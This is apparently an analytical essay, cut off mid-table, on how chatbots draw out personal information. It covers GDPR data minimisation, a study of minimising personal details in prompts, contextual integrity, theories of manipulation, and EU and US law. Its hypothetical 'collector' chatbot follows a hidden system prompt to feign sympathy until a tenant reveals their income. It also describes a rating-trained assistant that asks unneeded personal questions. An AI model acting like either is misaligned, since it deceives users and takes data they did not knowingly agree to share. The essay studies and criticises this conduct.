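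Many conversations may also be too short for a follow-up question to matter. Tannenbaum's audit covers 725,219 stored conversations, mostly requests for information. In the categories that make up 86% of them, fewer than 44% had a recorded depth of two or more. Tannenbaum could not establish exactly what the database counted as depth, but if it means exchanges, most of these people left after a single reply and didn't answer any question it ended with.

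This rival account explains a large share of what people disclose, probably most of it in ordinary use. It doesn't refute premise 3, because someone who volunteers a lot can still be led to reveal more. The tenant might mention the asthma unprompted and the break-up only when asked. But the rival account does suggest that elicitation matters most in long conversations, which a small number of people account for. In the companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, users had contributed an average of 439 turns but a median of 47. A chatbot that always asks one more question has many more chances to draw out personal information from the heaviest users.

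### The weakest premise

Premise 4 is hard to deny because it requires only that *some* of what people disclose is more than the task needs. For example, mentioning an income did not improve the tenant's letter, though the health assistant's questions could improve its advice. Premise 1 is well supported for approval and, in some products, for time spent. Premise 3 is well supported for direct questions.

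Premise 2 is the weakest, at least for ordinary assistants. These studies show that flattery can win good ratings and that emotional appeals can keep people in a conversation longer. They do not show that people who want a practical task done give higher ratings to an assistant that also asks about their lives, and the findings on empathy suggest that many would not. A developer could test this by adding a personal question to half of its assistant's replies and comparing the ratings.

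## How much personal information a task needs

Judging whether a disclosure is excessive requires knowing how much information the task needed. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets a standard for this. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which an organisation uses them, a principle it calls *data minimisation*.

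### Adequate, relevant and limited

The law does not define these terms, but the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains them in its guidance. Data are adequate if they are enough to fulfil the purpose, relevant if they have a rational link to it, and limited if the organisation holds no more than it needs for it. For a letter about broken heating, the data would be inadequate if they left out when the boiler failed. The tenant's break-up is not relevant to the letter. The child's asthma is relevant, but full medical records would be more than the letter needs.

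Data minimisation still requires collecting enough data for the task. The ICO treats having too little as a fault, for instance when an organisation makes a decision about someone without understanding the facts.

The necessary amount can also differ from person to person. In an example from the ICO, a recruitment agency sends every applicant a questionnaire with health questions that matter only for certain manual jobs. Those questions are excessive for someone who wants office work. Likewise, a chatbot that helps with housing letters shouldn't ask every tenant the same list of questions.

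European judges have read "necessary" strictly. The French railway company SNCF Connect made customers buying tickets online choose "Mr" or "Ms" so that it could address them personally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the judges found that this was not "objectively indispensable" to providing a train journey, because the company could greet everyone in neutral terms. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment* gives the ruling's more general rule that collecting data is not necessary if a less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same aim just as effectively. A company that wanted to know about the tenant's family only to make its chatbot sound friendlier would probably fail that test.

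### A purpose that keeps changing

A railway company knows what its customers want before they arrive, but a chatbot's provider does not. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Principles of Data Protection* that organisations should decide what they will use personal data for by the time they collect it. But in an open conversation, the user sets the purpose and can change it with every message.

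Suppose the tenant gets the letter and then asks whether they could afford to move. Their income of £1,700 a month, which wasn't needed for the letter, is now the most important fact. If they next ask how to tell the child about moving, the relevant fact may be the break-up rather than the income. A statement of purpose broad enough to cover all these requests, such as "helping users with whatever they ask", would rule out almost no personal information.

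The company also has its own purposes, such as choosing advertisements. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", which weakens data minimisation. King and colleagues warn that the race for training data may lead companies to undermine data minimisation.

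Kochar and colleagues propose measuring necessity against the task the user authorised. This is a better test for excess disclosure, because otherwise a company could make any question count as necessary by adding a purpose. But someone still has to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires, and users find this hard too. The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) often gave a chatbot sensitive details hoping for better answers, but struggled to judge how much each detail helped.

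### Searching for the least revealing prompt

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, found a way to measure this by trial and error. They looked for the least revealing version of a message that still gets a good enough answer. In simplified notation, the problem is:

maximise Priv(*x*′) subject to Util(*F*(*x*′)) ≥ *γ*

Here *x*′ is an edited version of the user's message, *F*(*x*′) is the model's answer to it, Priv measures privacy, Util measures the answer's quality, and *γ* is the lowest acceptable quality. The method sets this minimum first and then finds the most private message whose answer meets it.

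An edit can keep each personal detail, generalise it or remove it. "New York", for example, can stay as it is, become "a city in the U.S." or become a placeholder that marks a location. The search then works as follows:

1. A language model finds the personal details in the message.
2. The program tests each detail separately. If the answer is unacceptable both when the detail is removed and when it is generalised, the program always keeps that detail.
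3. It strips the other details as heavily as the tests allow and tries the resulting message.
4. If the answer is unacceptable, the program restores details one step at a time, always trying the most private remaining version next.
5. It stops at the first version that gets an acceptable answer.

Ten details can give 59,049 versions (3¹⁰), so the order matters. The researchers trained a small model to judge which of two versions is more private. It agreed with human judgements 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when at least four-fifths of the human raters agreed. In over half the cases, fewer than four-fifths of the raters agreed, so there is often no settled answer about which of two messages reveals more.

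The researchers ran the search on 315 everyday messages to chatbots and 218 multiple-choice questions from medicine and law. For the everyday messages, GPT-4o judged whether the new answer still covered every key point. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option five times out of five.

| Model that answered | Everyday: removed | Everyday: generalised | Everyday: kept | Multiple choice: removed |
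|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
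| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 could respond to the everyday messages without six of every seven personal details in them, while the smallest model needed most of them. How much personal information is needed depends on the model as well as the task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might need even less.

These percentages show how much personal information the model needs, which is less than the finished task needs. After the model answers, software replaces the placeholders with the real details. The tenant's letter has to include 4 Mill Court, but a model can write it with a placeholder for the address.

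The multiple-choice results are a poor guide to what patients should tell a chatbot. GPT-5 still chose the right answers to the medical questions with 95% of the health details removed, but the researchers had kept only questions that all nine models, even the smallest, reliably got right. The questions also listed the possible answers, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them may have been in the models' training data.

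### Models misjudge what they need

Zhou and colleagues also had the models decide, without a search, which details to keep, generalise or remove. They instructed the models to prefer removal if the answer would be just as good. On everyday messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the search removed 83% of the details for GPT-5, but GPT-5 removed only 14% on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 removed 1%, compared with 70% in the search. GPT-4.1 generalised 96% of the details and removed almost none.

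More capable models were not reliably better at this. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano removed 52% of the details, compared with 75% in the search. Asking a chatbot whether it needs a piece of information is therefore unreliable. A model that overestimates how much information it needs may also ask too many personal questions, though this experiment did not test that.

The method applies only to what users have already written. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) read 200 ShareGPT conversations from 2022 and 2023 and found that some users gradually revealed more sensitive information at ChatGPT's request. The search could strip details from those users' messages, but it couldn't show whether ChatGPT should have asked for them. It also can't identify missing information, so if the tenant never mentions the asthma, removing details won't show that the letter would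 be stronger with it.

*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) comes closer to testing requests for personal information. It checks whether an AI agent operating a phone asks for access to data its task does not need, and whether it fills in optional fields such as a date of birth. However, conversations lack the labels that forms can use to mark information as optional.

### Where the information goes

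Data minimisation concerns how much information an organisation collects and uses. *Contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory, concerns whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. To judge a flow, we need to know the type of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what conditions, such as in confidence. A parent can properly tell a doctor about a child's asthma, or mention it to a landlord to get a repair done sooner, but most people would object if the landlord told an advertiser about the asthma.

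A disclosure can meet one standard and fail the other. If the tenant tells a friend who is helping with the letter about the break-up, the tenant has disclosed more than the letter needs, but nobody has broken a norm. If the tenant instead gives a chatbot an ex-partner's private messages and asks whether the ex is seeing someone new, the chatbot needs the messages for that task, but sharing them breaks a norm because the ex-partner wrote them for the tenant alone.

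The information a task needs also depends on who receives it. An agent that books a plumber for the tenant should pass on the address and the fault, but not the break-up. In *ToolMinimize*, Li (2026) tested software that rewrites what agents send to outside services so that each receives only what it needs. Across 307 requests, the software reduced a measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and the requests remained valid. Such software also has to catch indirect clues, since the name of a cancer hospital can reveal a diagnosis.

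Contextual integrity is difficult to apply to chatbots because people have not settled which norms govern them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 300 American ChatGPT users each judged 30 imaginary cases in which someone shared their conversations. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate the sharing seemed. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference. The participants may have disliked all sharing, whoever received the data. The survey didn't cover what a chatbot may properly ask a user.

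### A friend's manner and a company's files

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, mostly Replika. The users tended to trust the companion but were wary of the company behind it. One said there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". A chatbot is unlikely to pass on what a user tells it to the user's friends, but all of it reaches the company, because the company runs the chatbot.

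A chatbot's friendly manner can make it harder for users to apply the norms of contextual integrity, because it can lead them to picture the wrong recipient of their information. One participant found it easy to overshare with an AI companion, "especially by mistake". Another was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like an intelligent box, than with a companion that felt more like a person. A companion's manner can therefore change which norms users follow without changing what the company does with their data.

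The participants still had the company in mind to some extent. Several gave false names, and some withheld photographs or their full names. All were active users, so the interviews don't show how people behave if they distrust companion chatbots or have stopped using them.

### Hard cases

In the tenant's letter, the asthma strengthens the claim, and both standards allow a parent to mention it. But the chatbot doesn't have that information until the tenant provides it. Asking whether the cold is affecting anyone's health will probably bring up only what the letter can use, while asking how the tenant is coping may also bring up the break-up and the income.

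The chatbot may not need to ask about anyone's health. It could write the letter and suggest that the tenant add a sentence if the cold is making anyone ill. The tenant could then mention the asthma in the letter without telling the chatbot. By the European court's reasoning, the question is unnecessary if this approach works just as well, though it might not for a tenant who finds writing difficult.

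Failing to ask a question can do more harm in a medical conversation. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back but doesn't mention that they take a blood thinner. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Even if only 3 in 100 people who ask this take a blood thinner, the chatbot should ask everyone about it, because it can't tell in advance who the three are. Whether a question is necessary therefore depends on whether the answer could change the advice, even if it usually doesn't.

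A chatbot could warn users not to combine ibuprofen with blood thinners without learning anything about them, but some users won't know that their pill is a blood thinner. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) found that people are often unsure what to tell a chatbot about their health. It recommends that chatbots make clear when they need complete information, such as a full description of symptoms.

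Personal disclosure is much of the purpose of a companion chatbot, so almost nothing users say about their lives is more than the task needs. But the people Chiu and Foote interviewed got emotional support while hiding their names, so a company evidently doesn't need to know who its users are to provide it. Deleting old conversations would not suit everyone, since several participants worried more about the company losing their data than about it collecting too much. Contextual integrity is more helpful here, because the main question is what else the company may do with what users tell the chatbot in confidence.

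A chatbot with memory may ask for information that would help only later. The ICO says organisations must not collect personal data on the off-chance that it will be useful, but may hold it for a foreseeable event that might never happen. For example, an employer can keep the blood groups of workers who do hazardous jobs, but not those of everyone else. If the tenant has asked for help until the boiler is repaired, the chatbot can reasonably ask when the landlord replied. But it shouldn't ask for the child's age in case that helps with a later request, such as a recipe, if the tenant wanted only a letter.

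Chatbots may also need much less of the information they already have. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), a model given the relevant 5% of a chat history's text did as well as one given all of it. This doesn't mean that a company could delete the rest, because the conversations were artificial and a different 5% may be relevant to the next question. The shortened history could also retain a preference the user had asked the chatbot to forget, so a company has to apply such requests to the stored conversations themselves.

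Finally, a task may involve someone who has not agreed to have their information shared. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT users disclosed other people's information as well as their own. The tenant can accept a risk to their own privacy, but not to a former partner's. Forbidding users to discuss other people would be unreasonable, because someone who needs advice about a violent partner has to describe that partner. But the advice rarely depends on the partner's name or employer.

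A chatbot can help protect users' privacy by asking for less personal information. One student in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* wanted a chatbot to classify the sentiment of some emails. The chatbot could have asked for only the text of the emails and told the student to leave out the senders' details.

### A working test of necessity

A personal question from a chatbot is necessary if it meets four conditions when the chatbot asks it:

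1. **Task:** it serves something the user has asked for, including any later help they have requested.
2. **Difference:** a plausible answer would noticeably improve the help or prevent harm.
3. **Alternatives:** a narrower question, a placeholder or a general warning would not work about as well.
4. **Destination:** the answer will go only where the user would expect, and the question asks for no more about other people than the task requires.

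The user decides what the task is and whether to answer a question. The company can't make a question necessary by adding its own purposes, such as advertising or training models. The chatbot has to judge first whether the task needs the information, but models are poor judges of this, so someone independent of the company should be able to check. That person should look only at the conversation up to the question, because the chatbot can't predict whether the answer will be useful.

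The chatbot should apply the test before each personal question, since the task may have changed. The company should apply it again before storing an answer or passing it on. Zhan and colleagues found that people who felt a chatbot was asking for too much generally preferred it to deal with their main concern before asking anything else. A chatbot should therefore usually leave optional questions until after it has helped, but it should ask about blood thinners before recommending ibuprofen.

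To help with the tenant's letter, the chatbot needs to ask when the heating failed. It can ask whether the cold is affecting anyone's health if suggesting that the tenant mention any health effects in the letter would not be enough. It does not need to ask whether the tenant is coping alone, because the answer would not improve the letter. If the tenant then says they feel overwhelmed and would like to talk, the task has changed and that question becomes reasonable.

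## When friendliness becomes manipulation, and what the law says

The test of necessity covers only what a chatbot asks for, and a chatbot can use unfair means even to get information that a task needs. It can also ask openly for information the task doesn't need. Comparing three chatbots helps us judge how a chatbot asks.

Three hypothetical chatbots could each lead someone to reveal personal information. The first, the collector, is a free letter-writing chatbot from a lender, with a hidden system prompt that tells it to feign sympathy until the tenant using it mentions their income. The second, the rated assistant, is an ordinary chatbot that nobody told to collect information. It asks the tenant whether they are coping alone because its training rewarded replies that raters found caring. The third, the support chatbot, belongs to a charity for people in distress, and its warmth helps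 a frightened user say for the first time that their partner hits them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. They define it as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Unlike people who give in to an argument or a threat, manipulated people don't know what influenced them. The tenant might say, "I told it because it was worried about us", when the chatbot actually asked because a lender wanted to know the tenant's income.

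On this account, the collector is manipulative even if the lender goes on to offer a good loan. The support chatbot isn't manipulative as long as the charity is open about its purpose, because users can easily guess why a support service is kind, even if they don't notice each effect of a kind phrase. The rated assistant is harder to judge, because Susser and colleagues think manipulators must intend to hide their influence, and nobody intended that here. The company loses that excuse once it learns that the question draws out details nobody needs and decides to keep asking it.

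On a second account, manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) argued that manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ought to be, for instance by making someone feel guilty over nothing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can offer reasons that people consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often avoids that scrutiny.

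Taken crudely, this account would wrongly count the support chatbot's warmth as manipulation, because warmth isn't an argument. Noggle's version works better here. If the user is afraid that nobody will believe them, and the chatbot's kindness eases that fear, their emotions fit the situation better than before. The collector does the opposite by making the tenant trust something that doesn't deserve it. The rated assistant could do either, depending on whether the tenant has good reason to trust it with the answer.

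The third account is that manipulators exploit a person's weakness against that person's interests. The weakness might be loneliness or the habit of answering a kind question. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which builds on Noggle, lists exploiting vulnerabilities as one sign of manipulation and treats whether the influence benefits the user as a separate question. It also describes personalized manipulation as especially troubling. Elicitation makes personalization easier. For example, if a tenant mentions a break-up, the chatbot can use it to offer sympathy later. The legal scholar Ryan Calo uses the term *disclosure ratcheting* for a related process in which a company nudges people into revealing more than they intended, then uses what it learns to improve its nudges.

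| Account | Collector | Rated assistant | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Only if the company knows the effect and keeps it | Not manipulative if its purpose is open |
| Bypassing reason | Manipulative | Unclear | Not manipulative on Noggle's version |
| Exploiting a weakness | Manipulative if the tenant loses by it | Depends on what happens to the answer | Not manipulative |

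Under the exploitation account, a chatbot that tricked people into admitting how much they drink so that it could help them would not be manipulative, because it served their interests. Most people would still feel tricked. The hidden-influence account explains why, and it best fits cases where chatbots get people to reveal information, because people can't weigh up a request without knowing what it is for.

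Its weak point is that it requires intent, since a trained model can acquire a habit nobody chose. Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining manipulation as careless influence, which doesn't require anyone to hide anything. By that definition, the rated assistant would be manipulative if its training rewarded it for sounding kind regardless of whether its questions gave the tenant a good reason to answer.

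### Is simulated care a lie?

A broader objection would apply to all three chatbots. Someone who says "I'm so sorry to hear that" claims to feel something. If a chatbot feels nothing, people who confide in it because it seems to care are acting on a false belief, even if the chatbot serves a good purpose.

The usual reply is that users know the care is simulated, and almost everyone Cao and colleagues interviewed knew this. A chatbot's sympathy may be a convention, like a cashier's "have a lovely day", which deceives nobody.

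If users know that a chatbot's care is simulated, that is a good answer to the charge of lying, but the care can still affect them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that seemed to come from teenagers. Some of the writers felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion they knew was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't show how common such feelings are.

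Users can also be right about whether a chatbot cares about them and still be wrong about something else. A shopper may know that a shop assistant's smile is professional without knowing that the assistant earns a bonus for every email address. Likewise, the tenant may see through the collector's sympathy and still not suspect that a lender wants to know their income. The harmful statement may have nothing to do with feelings. Zhan's reciprocal chatbots assured users of confidentiality, and a false promise of that kind misleads people whether or not they think the chatbot cares.

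Simulated care becomes part of a deception when it leads users to misunderstand the purpose of a question, but it isn't deceptive in itself when they understand that the care is simulated.

### Consent when the purpose is unknown

Suppose a doctor who sells pensions on the side asks a patient about their savings during a check-up. The patient answers, thinking the doctor wants to know about stress. The patient knows who is asking and chooses to reply, but has not agreed to help with a sales pitch.

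A user who knows that a chatbot is a machine can be in the same position. A gap in their knowledge matters if a reasonable user would have assumed a different purpose and would have answered differently had they known the real one. Some gaps don't matter, since nobody needs to know which data centre holds a chat to consent to it. The collector probably meets both conditions, while the support chatbot meets neither as long as the charity uses what people say only to help them.

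When the rated assistant asks the question, the only purpose is to sound kind. The company may later find a use for the answer, such as choosing ads. By answering, the tenant agreed to tell the assistant about the break-up, but that doesn't mean they agreed to the later use.

Rapport can also make it harder to refuse, but the pressure is fairly mild. People resist it every day when they turn down free samples, so rapport alone doesn't cancel consent. However, people don't always notice how much they reveal, as with the informants in the Scharff experiment. This is a better reason to doubt their consent, because nobody can consent to a disclosure they don't know they are making.

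### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The main rules differ in how directly they deal with elicitation.

| Rule | What it requires of a chatbot that elicits information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Has applied since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Users must know that they are dealing with an AI | Have applied since August 2026 |
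| GDPR | Fair collection, for a stated purpose, of no more than that purpose needs | Has applied since 2018 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | No unfair or deceptive practices | Long in force |
| California's SB 243 | A notice that the chatbot is artificial, if users might think otherwise | In force since January 2026 |

The AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The distortion must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

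The collector clearly uses a deceptive technique, and it probably distorts the tenant's behaviour, since they would not otherwise have told a lender what they earn. But revealing an income of £1,700 a month seldom causes significant harm by itself. The case would be stronger if the lender used the figure to sell the tenant a ruinous loan. A company can therefore manipulate people into disclosing personal information without breaking this rule, if significant harm is unlikely to follow.

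The assistant trained on ratings is even less likely to break the Act's ban, and the support chatbot is less likely still. An unintended effect on behaviour can be enough, and the Act's preamble says that a provider need not intend the harm. But the technique must still be *purposefully* manipulative or deceptive, which is hard to say of a habit that a model picked up from ratings. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission's guidelines class companion systems designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided that they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices.

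Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The tenant's lack of money might qualify. It is less clear that loneliness after a break-up would. The same harm threshold applies.

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Chatbots must now make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. Most ChatGPT users already know this, and they don't learn from the notice why the chatbot is asking about their family. The practices the EU added to the banned list on 2 December concern sexual images and child abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million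 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Data protection law and the Replika case

The GDPR applies even when there is no bad intention or significant harm. It counts collecting information as using it, so its rules apply as soon as the tenant answers. Companies must handle the information fairly, say what it is for when they collect it, and keep to data minimisation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has also warned social media companies against "emotional steering", which means using words or images to play on users' feelings so that they act against their own privacy interests. This describes the collector well, although the Board was thinking of screens and buttons.

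The collector would break these rules by hiding its purpose. The rated assistant might also break them, even though nobody intended it to, if it regularly gathers details that the user's task doesn't need. The support chatbot's kind manner is fine, but the law gives extra protection to anything its users say about their health, and the charity would need a specific ground for using that information, such as explicit consent.

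Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, so people must know who wants their information and why. Answering the collector's questions does not count as valid consent. But companies don't always need consent, because the law also lets them use ordinary personal data that is necessary to provide a service someone has signed up for.

Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, told Italy's data protection authority that it didn't collect sensitive data at all because users shared it spontaneously. It also argued that this sharing counted as explicit consent (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). If that were right, a company whose chatbot got people talking could treat whatever they said as permission to use the information. But someone who tells a companion chatbot about their depression hasn't agreed to any particular use of that fact.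 Some users may also have been answering the chatbot's questions rather than sharing spontaneously.

The Garante did not settle the point. It assessed Replika as it was on 2 February 2023, the day the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of data, had no age checks, and had an inadequate privacy policy. The policy, for example, was available only in English and did not distinguish between using data for conversations and using it to develop the model. None of these breaches depended on how Replika got people to talk. The Garante left it to a separate investigation to decide which legal bases would be valid.

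Garante Privacy's press release *AI* announced a €5 million fine against Luka on 19 May 2025, and the authority lists Luka's appeal as pending. The appeal may not settle much about elicitation either, because it could be decided on procedural grounds. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI almost entirely on one procedural point. Luka had also raised a procedural objection, arguing that it came under the Dutch authority because it had a base in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected this for lack of evidence.

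### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't mean to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

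The collector is probably deceptive, because many tenants would say less if they knew that a lender wanted the answer. Deception would be easier to prove if the collector also promised confidentiality. The rated assistant says nothing false about its purpose, and one unnecessary question is unlikely to count as a substantial injury. The support chatbot is legal if the charity keeps its promises.

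The FTC has acted against a human version of this problem. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC allegations that it had urged people to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health, promised to keep their information private, and then shared some of it with advertisers. The FTC objected that people had answered because of a promise the company broke, and the settlement didn't forbid BetterHelp to ask the questions. The case is therefore a useful precedent against chatbots that give false reassurances about privacy, but a poor one against chatbots that are only warm.

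On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they use or share what people say in conversations. These questions come closer to addressing how chatbots draw out personal information than anything in the Replika decision. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law or set rules for chatbots.

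The agency took stronger action in 2026. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong. Privacy policies also cover what happens to users' answers in much more detail than why a chatbot asked the questions.

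### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, among others. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Anyone harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

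The law doesn't limit what a companion chatbot may ask, and it doesn't require the chatbot to explain why it's asking. The collector may not count as a companion, since it only writes letters. If it does count, it could probably comply with a single line at the top of the screen. The rated assistant might be covered, because people form relationships with general-purpose chatbots. For the support chatbot, the suicide procedure matters most, and a warm manner may help that procedure work by getting people to say how bad things are.

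The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, has a more relevant rule. Under the act, agreement obtained through *dark patterns* is not consent. It defines these as interfaces designed or manipulated in a way that substantially impairs people's choices. A court could decide that a conversation counts as an interface. Even then, the rule would help only where the law requires consent, which it often doesn't for simply collecting information.

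### Children and teenagers

The rules for minors are stricter. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law, generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that know a user is under 13. Under the FTC's rule, a company also can't require a child to reveal more than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity. The FTC has since updated the rule, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

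A chatbot that refused to continue a story until a child named their school would break this rule. One that said it would love to know the school's name might not, because the child could carry on without answering. It would still need a parent's consent to collect the answer. COPPA does not protect anyone aged 13 or over.

SB 243's rules for minors apply to everyone under 18, but only if the operator knows the user's age group. The chatbot must tell these users that it is artificial and, by default, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. The reminders may help a teenager who has lost track of time, but the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied suggest that a teenager can know a companion is artificial and still feel obliged to it.

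The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to age, so a chatbot that played on a child's trust would meet that part of the test more easily. The harm would still have to be significant. Under the GDPR, children aged 16 or over can consent for themselves to online services using their data, and some countries set the age as low as 13.

The Garante's Replika decision used a simpler argument. Luka said its service was for adults only, so any data it held about children was more than the service needed, and this broke the rule on data minimisation. It didn't matter how Replika had obtained the data. When the Garante tested the age checks Luka had since added, it found that a child could register with a false date of birth, correct it afterwards and keep using the app. The 24-hour wait before trying another date didn't work in a private browsing window.

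On 3 July 2026 the Garante also fined Character Technologies, the company behind the role-playing service Character.AI, €158,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the problems included an inadequate privacy notice, a late assessment of the risks to users' data, and weaknesses in age checks and protections for minors. Unlike Replika, Character.AI allowed minors to use its service, so the Garante could not treat everything they said as excess data. To decide how much was excess, it would have had to examine the questions the characters asked them.

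## How to measure whether an assistant elicits too much

A regulator checking whether a chatbot elicits too much personal information could count the personal questions it asks, the private details its users reveal, or the additional details they reveal because of how it talks. A chatbot can do badly on one of these measures and well on another.

### Three measures

The *unneeded-question share* describes what the assistant does:

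*U* = personal questions the task does not need ÷ all personal questions

A question is personal if its answer would be a fact about the user or someone else. The test of necessity determines whether the task requires that answer.

*Weighted excess* describes what one user discloses:

*E* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

The sum runs over every personal detail that the task does not need, so details it does need add nothing to *E*, however private they are. For each detail in the sum, *x* is 1 if the user disclosed it and 0 if not, and *w* is a weight for how sensitive it is.

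*Elicited excess* compares two assistants:

Δ = average *E* with the assistant − average *E* with a neutral assistant

Researchers give the assistant being tested and a neutral assistant the same task, and randomly assign each user to one of them. The neutral assistant asks only for the information the task needs, in a plain tone. It has to be as good at the task as the other assistant, because people may say less to a chatbot that isn't helping them.

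Somebody has to choose the weights, and people disagree about what is sensitive. Surveys could help. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, for example, asked users how sensitive they found chatbot data compared with other personal information. But an average weight for a home address would be far too low for a tenant hiding from a violent former partner. Researchers can at least check whether their conclusions hold with different weights.

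### The tenant's letter in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. In the warm conversation, the chatbot asks the tenant six personal questions. Three are about the address, the fault and the dates, which the letter needs. The other three are about how the tenant is coping, whether anyone else is in the cold, and whether the tenant is handling it alone. If the question about other people counts as necessary, because it may bring up the asthma, *U* is 2/6, or 33%. If it doesn't, *U* is 3/6, or 50%. In the plain conversation, *U* is 0.

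Now suppose the weights run from 1 to 5, with 3 for the break-up, 4 for the income and 5 for the child's asthma. The tenant's *E* is 3 + 4 = 7 if the asthma has to be in the letter, and 12 if it doesn't. Because this one disputed detail changes *E* so much, researchers should report both values.

Neither figure shows whether the chatbot's manner made the tenant say more. To find out, researchers could randomly assign 200 tenants to the two chatbots and treat the asthma as necessary information.

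| | Mention the break-up (weight 3) | Mention their income (weight 4) | Average *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot, 100 tenants | 60 | 40 | 3.4 |
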